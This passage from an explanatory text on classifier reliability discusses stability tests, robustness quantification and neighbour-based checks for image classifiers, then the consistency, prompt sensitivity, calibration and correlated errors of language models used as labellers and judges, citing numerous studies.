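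Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people improved when they learned the AI's overall accuracy. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested warnings about the kinds of cases an AI tends to get wrong. With one pair of similar woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people with no AI, and adding the warning removed this harm. In another task, the warnings mainly led people to rely on the AI more in cases without a warning.

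The scan classifier has a confidence of 0.99 in 28 of its 100 mistakes, and a doctor who sees such a high score may be less likely to question the result. A clinic could test this by having its doctors read old scans with known diagnoses, with and without the confidence score. The scans would need to include enough confident mistakes to measure how many the doctors catch.

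## Whether stability tests add anything to confidence

Before trusting a label, a clinic could blur or brighten the photograph slightly and see whether the classifier still gives the same answer. The argument for doing this has four steps:

1. A correct prediction is more likely than a wrong one to survive small changes to the image.
2. The clinic can check whether a prediction survives without knowing the correct label.
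3. The result contains information about correctness that the classifier's confidence lacks.
4. Checking for survival should therefore find mistakes better than confidence alone.

The first two claims are easy to accept. The third is much more doubtful, at least for neural networks on ordinary images.

### The Decision Consistency Framework

Kalita and Singh put the argument to the test with their Decision Consistency Framework. It makes six altered copies of each image. One is rotated by two degrees, and the others have slightly more brightness, more contrast, faint random noise, a mild blur or JPEG compression. The classifier labels all six, which gives three quantities:

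- Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original label.
- Confidence deviation is the average change in softmax confidence, ignoring its direction.
- The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation.

If five of the six copies keep the label and the confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the consistency score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89. The confidence deviation is zero even if the label changes from "cat" with confidence 0.8 to "dog" with confidence 0.8. Kalita and Singh tried three other definitions, but none changed the overall result.

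### Why the margin already predicts most flips

Suppose that altering an image changes the logit of each class $j$ by $\Delta_j$ and flips the label from class $a$ to class $b$. Let $\|\Delta\|$ be the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all classes.

1. On the original image, the logit of $a$ was higher than that of $b$ by at least the margin $\gamma$, because $b$ was at best the runner-up.
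2. On the altered image, $b$ has caught up. The fall in one logit and the rise in the other must together cover the gap, so $\gamma \leq |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$.
3. For any two numbers, $(|\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|)^2 \leq 2(\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2)$, because the right side exceeds the left by $(|\Delta_a| - |\Delta_b|)^2$, which is never negative.

Taking square roots gives

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

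A logit change of size 1.5 can reduce the margin by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 1.5$, or about 2.1, so it cannot flip a prediction with a margin of 3. The smallest change that could flip it lowers the winning logit by 1.5 and raises the runner-up by 1.5, and its size is about 2.1.

Whether a prediction flips when the image is perturbed depends on its margin and on how the logits move. The margin is already in the classifier's output for the original image, so stability can add information only if the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for correct ones that started with the same logits. Kalita and Singh proved that if they don't, no score that includes stability can rank mistakes better than the best possible score computed from the original logits.

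Softmax confidence isn't necessarily that best possible score, so the proof doesn't rule out a practical gain. The researchers therefore sorted the images in each of 84 evaluations into ten groups with similar margins and checked whether the size of the logit change separated correct from wrong predictions within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing.

### The results on ordinary images

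Kalita and Singh compared the scores in 201 evaluations on three sets of everyday photographs and one of retinal images. "Frozen" networks in the table keep the weights they learned from ImageNet in every layer but the last, which is newly trained. The figures are AUROCs for separating correct predictions from mistakes.

| Models | Evaluations | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
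|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen assorted designs | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Label stability identifies correct predictions better than guessing does, but softmax confidence was better on average in every family of models. For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score was 0.057 lower than confidence (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

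Label stability did not help identify confident mistakes, which are the ones a clinic would most like help catching. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

Altered copies can still be useful if their predictions are averaged. For the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies gave confidences with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 from the original image alone. Averaging probably improves the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas counting flips discards most of the information in the copies.

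### Noise and attacks

The redundancy argument assumes that the size of the logit change is unrelated to correctness once the logits are known. Random noise can break this assumption by making a network confident in a label that depends on the noise. On CIFAR-10 pictures with four kinds of added noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. On these pictures, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most useful test because it removes some of the noise, which is likely to change a label that depends on it.

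The advantage appeared only with noise. On blurred pictures, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin. A formula that combined stability with confidence gained only 0.009 on noisy pictures when the researchers fitted it to clean ones, and 0.002 when they fitted it to other kinds of damage. It gained 0.067 when the fitting data included other kinds of noise. A clinic whose camera produces noisy photographs could benefit, but only if it knew about the noise and had labelled examples of it.

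Confidence is even more misleading under deliberate attack. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent to change each pixel value in a picture by up to 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255, then tried to tell the attacked pictures from the clean ones. With changes of up to 2 steps, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. With changes of up to 8 steps, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.02.

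However, an AUROC of 0.02 means that confidence ranked the pictures almost perfectly backwards. The attack made the network so confident that flagging the *most* confident pictures would have given an AUROC of 0.98, better than the consistency score. At 2 steps, the same rule would give only 0.63, so stability has a clearer advantage against weak attacks. Measuring how far the network's internal features moved worked better than the consistency score at all three strengths, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.94.

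An attacker who knows about the stability test can also try to pass it. When the attack put heavy weight on stability, the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.05 at 8 steps, but only 9% of the attacks still changed the label. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker can rarely both change the label and pass the test. But at their intermediate setting, 86% of the attacks changed the label, and the AUROC for detecting them was only 0.67.

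### Stable mistakes on retinal images

One frozen network classified only 63% of the retinal images in OCTMNIST correctly, but its labels stayed the same under 91% of the alterations. One alteration, a two-degree rotation, could not change any label because it left every pixel of such small images unchanged. Without the rotation, the figure was still about 90%.

The network correctly labelled only 12% of the images that showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels. Drusen made up 8% of the training images and a quarter of the test images. Another network of the same design, trained only on these retinal images, was 75% accurate and more stable, at 95%, so poorly adapted features from ImageNet probably do not fully explain the result.

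Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training data. The resulting network recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but its predictions for those pictures stayed the same under 82% of the alterations. A class that is rare in training can lead to mistakes that mild alterations don't expose. A clinic would find such mistakes by checking how many of the patients with each disease the classifier identifies.

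### A certificate against flips

The flip-margin inequality has a more practical use. Combined with split conformal prediction, it can certify that an image is unlikely to flip, without altering that image at all:

1. Take 999 unlabelled photographs and make the six altered copies of each.
2. For each photograph, find the copy with the largest logit change and multiply the size of that change by $\sqrt{2}$.
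3. Sort the results. For a 5% risk, the threshold is the 950th smallest.
4. Certify a new photograph if its margin is above the threshold.

A certified photograph's label can change only if the photograph's own result in step 2 would exceed the threshold. If the photograph comes from the same population as the 999, the probability of this is at most 5%.

At the 5% level, Kalita and Singh certified 23% of images on average, and only 0.02% of all images were certified and then flipped. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the others. This gap is expected, since certification simply selects predictions with large margins.

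The guarantee is weaker than it may seem because it limits the share of all images that are certified and whose labels flip, rather than the share of certified images whose labels flip. If 23% of images are certified, a 5% limit would allow more than a fifth of the certified labels to flip. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of images were certified, so the guarantee would have held even if all of their labels had flipped. The certificate also covers only the six alterations, and a certified label can still be wrong.

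### How wrong the model could be

Adrián Detavernier and Jasper De Bock of Ghent University study a different kind of stability, which is how inaccurate the model's learned probabilities could be before its prediction for a fixed input would change. In *Robustness quantification* (2025), they contrast this with uncertainty measures, which try to estimate how inaccurate the probabilities actually are. Such estimates are hard to make from training data alone, particularly if the population has changed.

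Their simplest example is the naive Bayes classifier. It multiplies the share of each class by the probability of each feature within that class, as if the features were independent there, and chooses the class with the largest product. Suppose such a classifier decides on referral from two entries in a patient's record. These probabilities are invented:

| | Needs referral | Needs no referral |
|---|---|---|
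| Share of patients | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| No diabetes | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Blurred vision | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For a patient with type 2 diabetes and blurred vision, the products are 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144 for referral and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016 for no referral. The confidence in "referral" is 0.144/0.160, or 0.90. For a patient with type 1 diabetes and blurred vision, both products are a tenth as large, so the confidence is still 0.90.

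Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of each learned distribution is wrong and could be replaced by any other distribution. In the worst case for "referral", every probability $p$ in its product shrinks to $(1-\varepsilon)p$, and every probability $p$ in the rival product grows to $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$. The local robustness of a prediction is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the rival product equals the predicted class's product.

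With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the type 2 patient's products become 0.105 and 0.044, so the label stays the same. The type 1 patient's become 0.0105 and 0.0184, and the label changes. Solving for the point where the products are equal gives

| Patient | Confidence | Local robustness | Global robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, blurred vision | 0.90 | 0.185 | 0.113 |
| Type 1 diabetes, blurred vision | 0.90 | 0.069 | 0.013 |

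Global robustness is the largest share $\varepsilon$ of the whole joint distribution that can be wrong without changing the prediction, even if the wrong part doesn't keep the naive Bayes structure. It equals $D/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the difference between the two largest products. Unlike confidence, both measures depend on how common the patient's combination of features is. A small error in the model can overturn a prediction about a rare kind of patient.

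### Comparisons with uncertainty measures

Detavernier and De Bock first tested the idea on artificial data with training sets of only 25 to 100 cases. Both kinds of robustness ranked predictions about as well as the uncertainty measures did when there was enough data and no distribution shift. They did better as the training sets shrank and the shift grew.

The results on real data were less one-sided. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) found no clear winner. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compared more widely, testing eight measures on 14 data sets, such as medical records and credit applications. It scored each measure by the average accuracy over all shares of cases answered, which is one minus the AURC. The table also uses its published figures to compare local robustness with plain confidence. Generative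 forests are a version of random forests that also model how probable each case is.

| Setting | Local robustness best of all eight | Local robustness better than plain confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, normal training | 6 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Generative forests, normal training | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 training cases, a fifth of feature values corrupted | 9 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

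Local robustness was the best measure more often than any other in all three settings. For naive Bayes with normal training, though, it was only slightly better than confidence overall and could do much worse. On one set of heart scans, its average accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 94.6% for confidence. Global robustness was not competitive.

In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) tried two more ways to define how far the local probabilities may move. All three versions were competitive on 11 data sets, but they declined to name a best measure because the ranking depended on the model and on how many cases they rejected.

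The results also suggest that robustness helped the forests so much because their highest confidence scores were misleading. Accuracy was 81% on the most confident tenth of the forests' predictions, lower than the 84% on the most confident nine-tenths. On the most robust tenth, it was 90% to 91%. An uncertainty measure that compares ten retrained copies of the forest reached 92%, but robustness needs no retraining.

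#### Combining the two

Robustness and uncertainty measures often identify different cases as untrustworthy, so Detavernier and De Bock also combined them. They ranked the cases by each measure and took a weighted average of the two ranks, choosing the weight from the training data. In the 2025 comparison on real data, the combination was usually the best or a close second.

The 2026 results are weaker than a count of wins suggests. For naive Bayes, combining local robustness with an uncertainty measure beat both measures alone on only 4 of the 14 data sets, and on five others robustness was given zero weight. For the forests, the combination beat both on two data sets and used only one measure on the other 12. The method mostly amounts to choosing between the two measures, and it sometimes chooses the worse one.

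### Why the two groups' findings need not conflict

Kalita and Singh tested neural networks by altering only the images they classify. Detavernier and De Bock altered only the model's probabilities, and they tested much simpler models on tables of at most 3,000 records, where the learned probabilities are more likely to be poor.

A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each combination of features is, but a neural network's softmax output contains only the class probabilities for a given image. In the diabetes example, the two patients would have identical softmax outputs.

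Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extended the idea to any classifier that outputs class probabilities. They measure the distance between two distributions by how much the odds between events can differ. With this distance, robustness has a simple formula. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest class probabilities, it is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1} = 1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

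For the scan with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, this measure is 0.89. Under softmax, $p_2/p_1$ equals $e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the logit margin. The measure therefore ranks a neural network's predictions in the same order as the margin and is no better than the margin for finding mistakes. Lassance and De Bock also warn that it may favour overconfident predictions, and recommend calibrating the model first.

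The measure can still help in choosing between models. Lassance and De Bock used the most accurate of three tree-based classifiers, but switched to the second most accurate when its prediction was sufficiently more robust. One version of this method did better than always using the most accurate classifier on 11 of 15 data sets, and on 12 when 5% of the training labels were corrupted.

Local robustness might add more for deep networks, because it uses the model's internals. Detavernier and De Bock suggest extending it to image classification, but they have tested it only on naive Bayes classifiers and generative forests. Evidence so far shows both kinds of stability to be most useful where confidence is misleading.

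### Support from nearby training cases

A classifier can also check whether similar training cases support its answer. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, call a classifier with such a check an epistemic classifier, after the philosophical view that knowledge requires a justified belief. For each new input, it finds the training examples within a set distance, both in the input itself and in selected layers of the network, and collects their labels. It then adds one of three verdicts to its prediction:

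- "I know" if all the nearby examples have the predicted label.
- "I may know" if some have the predicted label and others do not.
- "I don't know" if none has the predicted label, or if any of the selected layers has no nearby examples.

Unlike a single low confidence score, the separate results can indicate why a case is uncertain. Mixed labels suggest that it is ambiguous, and an empty neighbourhood suggests that it is unfamiliar.

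Virani and colleagues compared the epistemic classifier with a softmax threshold that accepted a similar share of ordinary inputs. The two did almost equally well on ordinary handwritten digits. The threshold accepted 62% and was right on 99.8% of those, while the epistemic classifier accepted 59% and was right on 99.7%. On digits altered by an attack, the threshold still accepted 85% and was right on only 3% of those, while the epistemic classifier accepted practically none. On attacked traffic signs, the threshold accepted 63% and the epistemic classifier 14%. The attacks targeted only the network, so an attacker who also tried to imitate the nearby training examples might do better.

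A cautious classifier can hold back many correct predictions on ordinary inputs. The traffic-sign network was 97% accurate, but the epistemic classifier labelled only 49% of ordinary signs "I know", and 95% of the predictions it held back were correct. At that rate, a clinic that sent every held-back case to a specialist would reduce the specialist's work by less than half.

The method also depends on a sensible measure of similarity. Virani and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary distance in the pixels and early layers often fails to reflect what an image shows, and that searching large layers is slow. *Variational Encoder-based Reliable Classification* (2020) attributes many unnecessary "I may know" and "I don't know" verdicts to this distance. It proposes using an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a short description and then reconstructs it. The classifier looks for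 neighbours among the compressed descriptions and also considers how accurately the network reconstructs the input. For retinal scans, the description would have to preserve the small signs of disease, because otherwise a diseased eye's nearest neighbours could be healthy eyes, which would wrongly support a healthy result.

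## Language models used as classifiers

The scan classifier learned its task from labelled photographs, but a general language model can sort texts into classes without such training. It is a neural network trained on a huge collection of writing to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An instruction, or prompt, is enough to turn it into a classifier. Companies use prompted classifiers to moderate posts and grade the output of other AI systems, and social scientists use them to label research data. One such prompt, from *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), defines offensive language and hate speech, lists the permitted labels, gives an example and ends with the tweet to be classified. The model's reply, such as "OL, NH" for offensive but not hateful, is the classification.

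A fine-tuned language model's answers can change with the random seed used in training, but a prompted model isn't trained for the task, so there is no seed to vary. The prompt is part of the classifier, and changing one sentence of it creates a new classifier that needs testing as much as a retrained one does. The provider can also replace the model, so a clinic that sorts opticians' letters with a commercial model could end up with a different classifier without changing anything itself. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that many commercial providers don't fully document their updates. It recommends keeping records of prompts and model versions, and considering a model with downloadable weights.

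### The same prompt twice

At each step the network gives every possible next token a softmax probability, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A temperature setting works as in temperature scaling, so a low value favours the most probable token. At temperature zero the program always takes that token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time.

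A language model often gives different outputs for the same input, even with random sampling turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and fast software splits up its long sums differently for batches of different sizes. The result for one user therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is.

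The company's engineers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". All 1,000 replies were identical when the engineers used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, but in a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

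A one-word label is less likely to change between runs than a long reply, because at temperature zero rounding can change it only when two labels are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly vary between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 vary significantly, so labels for borderline texts are the most likely to change. Small differences can grow more when the model writes out its reasoning before the label. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) used language models to find software tests that pass or fail unpredictably. Between repeats of the same prompt, 0% to 25% of the labels differed. For GPT-4o and GPT-OSS, the least repeatable prompt was one that asked for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples.

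Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each, at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of one model's verdicts and 13.9% of the other's differed from that model's majority verdict on the task. Each model gave the same verdict every time on at least eight tasks, but on eight others more than 20% of its verdicts were in the minority. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so this was a severe test. The order of the two answers also changed between trials, so not all of the variation is chance. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

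### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the others. Many studies of prompted classifiers therefore report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between two labellers, and $p_e$ is the agreement they would reach if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The invented scan classifier labels 22% of the test scans "referral", and 20% of the scans need referral, so $p_e = 0.22 \times 0.20 + 0.78 \times 0.80 = 0.668$.

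| Compared with the correct labels | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan classifier, test set | 90% | 66.8% | 0.70 |
| Scan classifier, clinic where 5% need referral | 91.9% | 85.0% | 0.46 |
| Always "no referral", test set | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Kappa shows that the useless program is useless. But it falls from 0.70 to 0.46 at the clinic, although only the share of patients who need referral has changed. Kappas from tasks with different class proportions are therefore not directly comparable.

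Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference in real data. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled the errors in transcripts of AI systems at work. They agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, but their kappa was only 0.47. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them 88.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two labellers. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran identical grading prompts five times and got a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 at a temperature just above zero and 0.39 at 0.7. Temperature had little effect on DeepSeek-V4 Pro with reasoning switched on, for which *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found a kappa between runs of about 0.77 to 0.80 at every temperature tested from 0 to 1.

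### Wording, order and format

A classifier that gives the same labels on every run may still give different ones when the prompt is restructured. Reiter and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets using 12 defensible prompt designs. The prompts asked about offensive language and hate speech separately or together, in either order. They contained one tweet or six, with or without a request for a confidence score. The researchers ran each design three times and compared designs using each tweet's most common label. The table gives average kappas for five of the models.

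| Model | Repeated runs | Different designs | Human majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| *Median, all seven models* | *0.91* | *0.76* | *0.54* |

Llama 4 was the most repeatable model, but four of the other six agreed better with human labels. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. Sampling error for 3,000 tweets is about 1.7 percentage points either way, but Reiter and colleagues put the uncertainty at 17.7 points when they include the choice of model and design. That figure is probably too pessimistic for a careful researcher, who would check candidate models against human labels and discard one like Llama 3.1 8B, whose own labels for the same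 tweets barely agree.

No simple correction removes the effect. Showing six tweets at a time raised the hate speech figure for three models and lowered it for four. People are also sensitive to the design. Across five versions of the task for human labellers, the standard deviation of the two figures was about 3 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the models, although the models received different versions.

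Those experiments kept the wording fixed, but Subasic and colleagues compared an original grading prompt with four paraphrases. For example, one version used "understandable" where another used "clear and easy to comprehend". Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, fell from 0.89 with identical prompts to an average of about 0.40 with varied ones, according to the main table (the text also gives 0.24). Ten people given the same varied instructions reached 0.80.

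The contrast is somewhat overstated. Reviewers scored pairs of prompts on whether they set the same task, and the average was only 76 out of 100, so some paraphrases may have changed the task. Many of the tasks also used scales of up to ten points, and Fleiss' kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement. The claim that newer models are also sensitive to wording is based on how often GPT-5.1 agreed with GPT-4o, which doesn't measure that sensitivity.

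In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), yes-or-no labels from a newer model changed less when the prompt was reworded. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation, and three rewordings of the prompt reproduced the original label for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the tasks. According to *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), sensitivity to prompt wording is worst in tasks that require interpretation, and a majority vote over several prompts only partly solves it.

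The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer labelled A on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 tasks. Yagubyan attributes this to A coming first, but also says the order was random, so a real preference for some of those answers may have contributed. Running each comparison in both orders and counting the reversals would show whether order affected the choices.

Some of this instability probably comes from the texts rather than the models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders. The recent models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided people. Clearer instructions increased agreement among both models and coders. The three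 researchers were the coders, and GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped write the instructions. But the main findings held with detailed instructions from three of the original studies. A team whose labels change with the wording should therefore check whether its categories are clear before attributing the changes to the model.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A prompted classifier can supply confidence in three ways: the probability of the label's token, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is, and the share of repeated runs that give the same label. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that good calibration of one doesn't imply good calibration of another. Many providers don't return token probabilities, so users often can't use the first.

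The confidence that language models state is coarse, so many labels share the same value. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values for a whole set of film-review sentences, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. A user could reach 97.9% accuracy by holding back the least confident 23.6% of labels, but reaching 98% meant holding back 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

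The researchers' remedy is to calculate the score from the probabilities of the digits. If the model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the score becomes $10 \times (0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 8) + 5 = 92$. With these finer scores, holding back 28.1% was enough for 98% accuracy. The next table gives averages over four classification tasks. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

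| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Probability of the label's token | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Share of four runs that agree | 0.57 | 0.30 |

None of these scores is good, and their ranking may not carry over to other prompts. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, fixed the answers of five open models and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Changing the text reversed which of the two scores was better in 8 of 20 settings. Token probabilities are therefore best read after the prompt that produced the label, though even there they were too high on average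 in all 20 settings.

Calibration varies widely among newer models. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's most confident answers to the easier version of the questions had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same version. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. The difference in calibration between stated confidence and token probabilities can also depend on the language. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities, although the two were about equal in English.

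A language model may contain good information about its own accuracy even when its stated confidence is poorly calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted well-calibrated estimates of accuracy from models' internal activity, but the models' stated confidence hardly followed those estimates.

Stated confidence can still help identify labels that are likely to change between designs. Reiter and colleagues conclude that it doesn't measure stability across designs, but their results are more favourable. Its ECE was only 0.05 to 0.06 as a forecast of whether another design would give the same label, compared with 0.11 to 0.16 for agreement with the human majority. As a way to identify tweets whose labels changed between designs, low confidence had an AUROC of 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and about 0.7 for the weakest model. Any confidence threshold has to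 suit the format, because showing six tweets at a time lowered the average confidence in offensive-language labels by 6.6 points.

### A consistent label and a correct one

Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, used Gemini 3 Pro to sort 191 position papers, which argue for a view about machine learning research, into four types. Gemini labelled each paper three times, and the researchers used the majority label. Under these labels, 74.9% of the papers were "reformist", meaning they proposed changes to an existing practice. The researchers then checked the labels with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with one person who could not see either model's labels.

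They point out that the large reformist class inflates raw agreement. If every labeller used the four types in Gemini's proportions, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.59, which allows a rough calculation of kappa:

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with itself, three runs | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gemini with Claude | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Gemini with the blinded person | 0.81 | 0.53 |

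The 0.90 measures repeatability and would be just as high if Gemini made the same mistakes every time. The 0.81 is better evidence of correctness, but it relies on one person's reading, which could also be wrong, and with 191 papers its margin of error is more than five points. The labels are good enough for the paper's main claim. Even if every label that Claude disputed had wrongly been "reformist", about 60% of the papers would still be reformist. The labels would be much weaker grounds for a decision about a single paper.

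On harder questions, how consistently a model answers can be almost useless for predicting whether it is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was right 52% of the time, compared with 48% across all questions.

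### When several models agree

Asking different models seems a better check than asking one model repeatedly, but they may share their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If $\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' mistakes, then $k$ models are worth about

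$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent votes. With $k = 9$ and $\phi = 0.39$, that is 2.2. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never exceed $1/\phi$, or about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human labellers was 5.8.

The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. All nine models chose the same label for 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those unanimous labels were wrong. Independent judges of that accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the 29 labels may be defensible, since the data set includes many sentences that people disagreed about. But models also make the same errors where the answers are less open to interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5%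 for the best single model.

Language models may make the same errors because they share training data, as *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) suggests. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement to choose which texts people review, which makes good use of the reviewers' time. The reviewers also need a random sample of the texts on which the models agree, as in the search for wrong labels in test sets.
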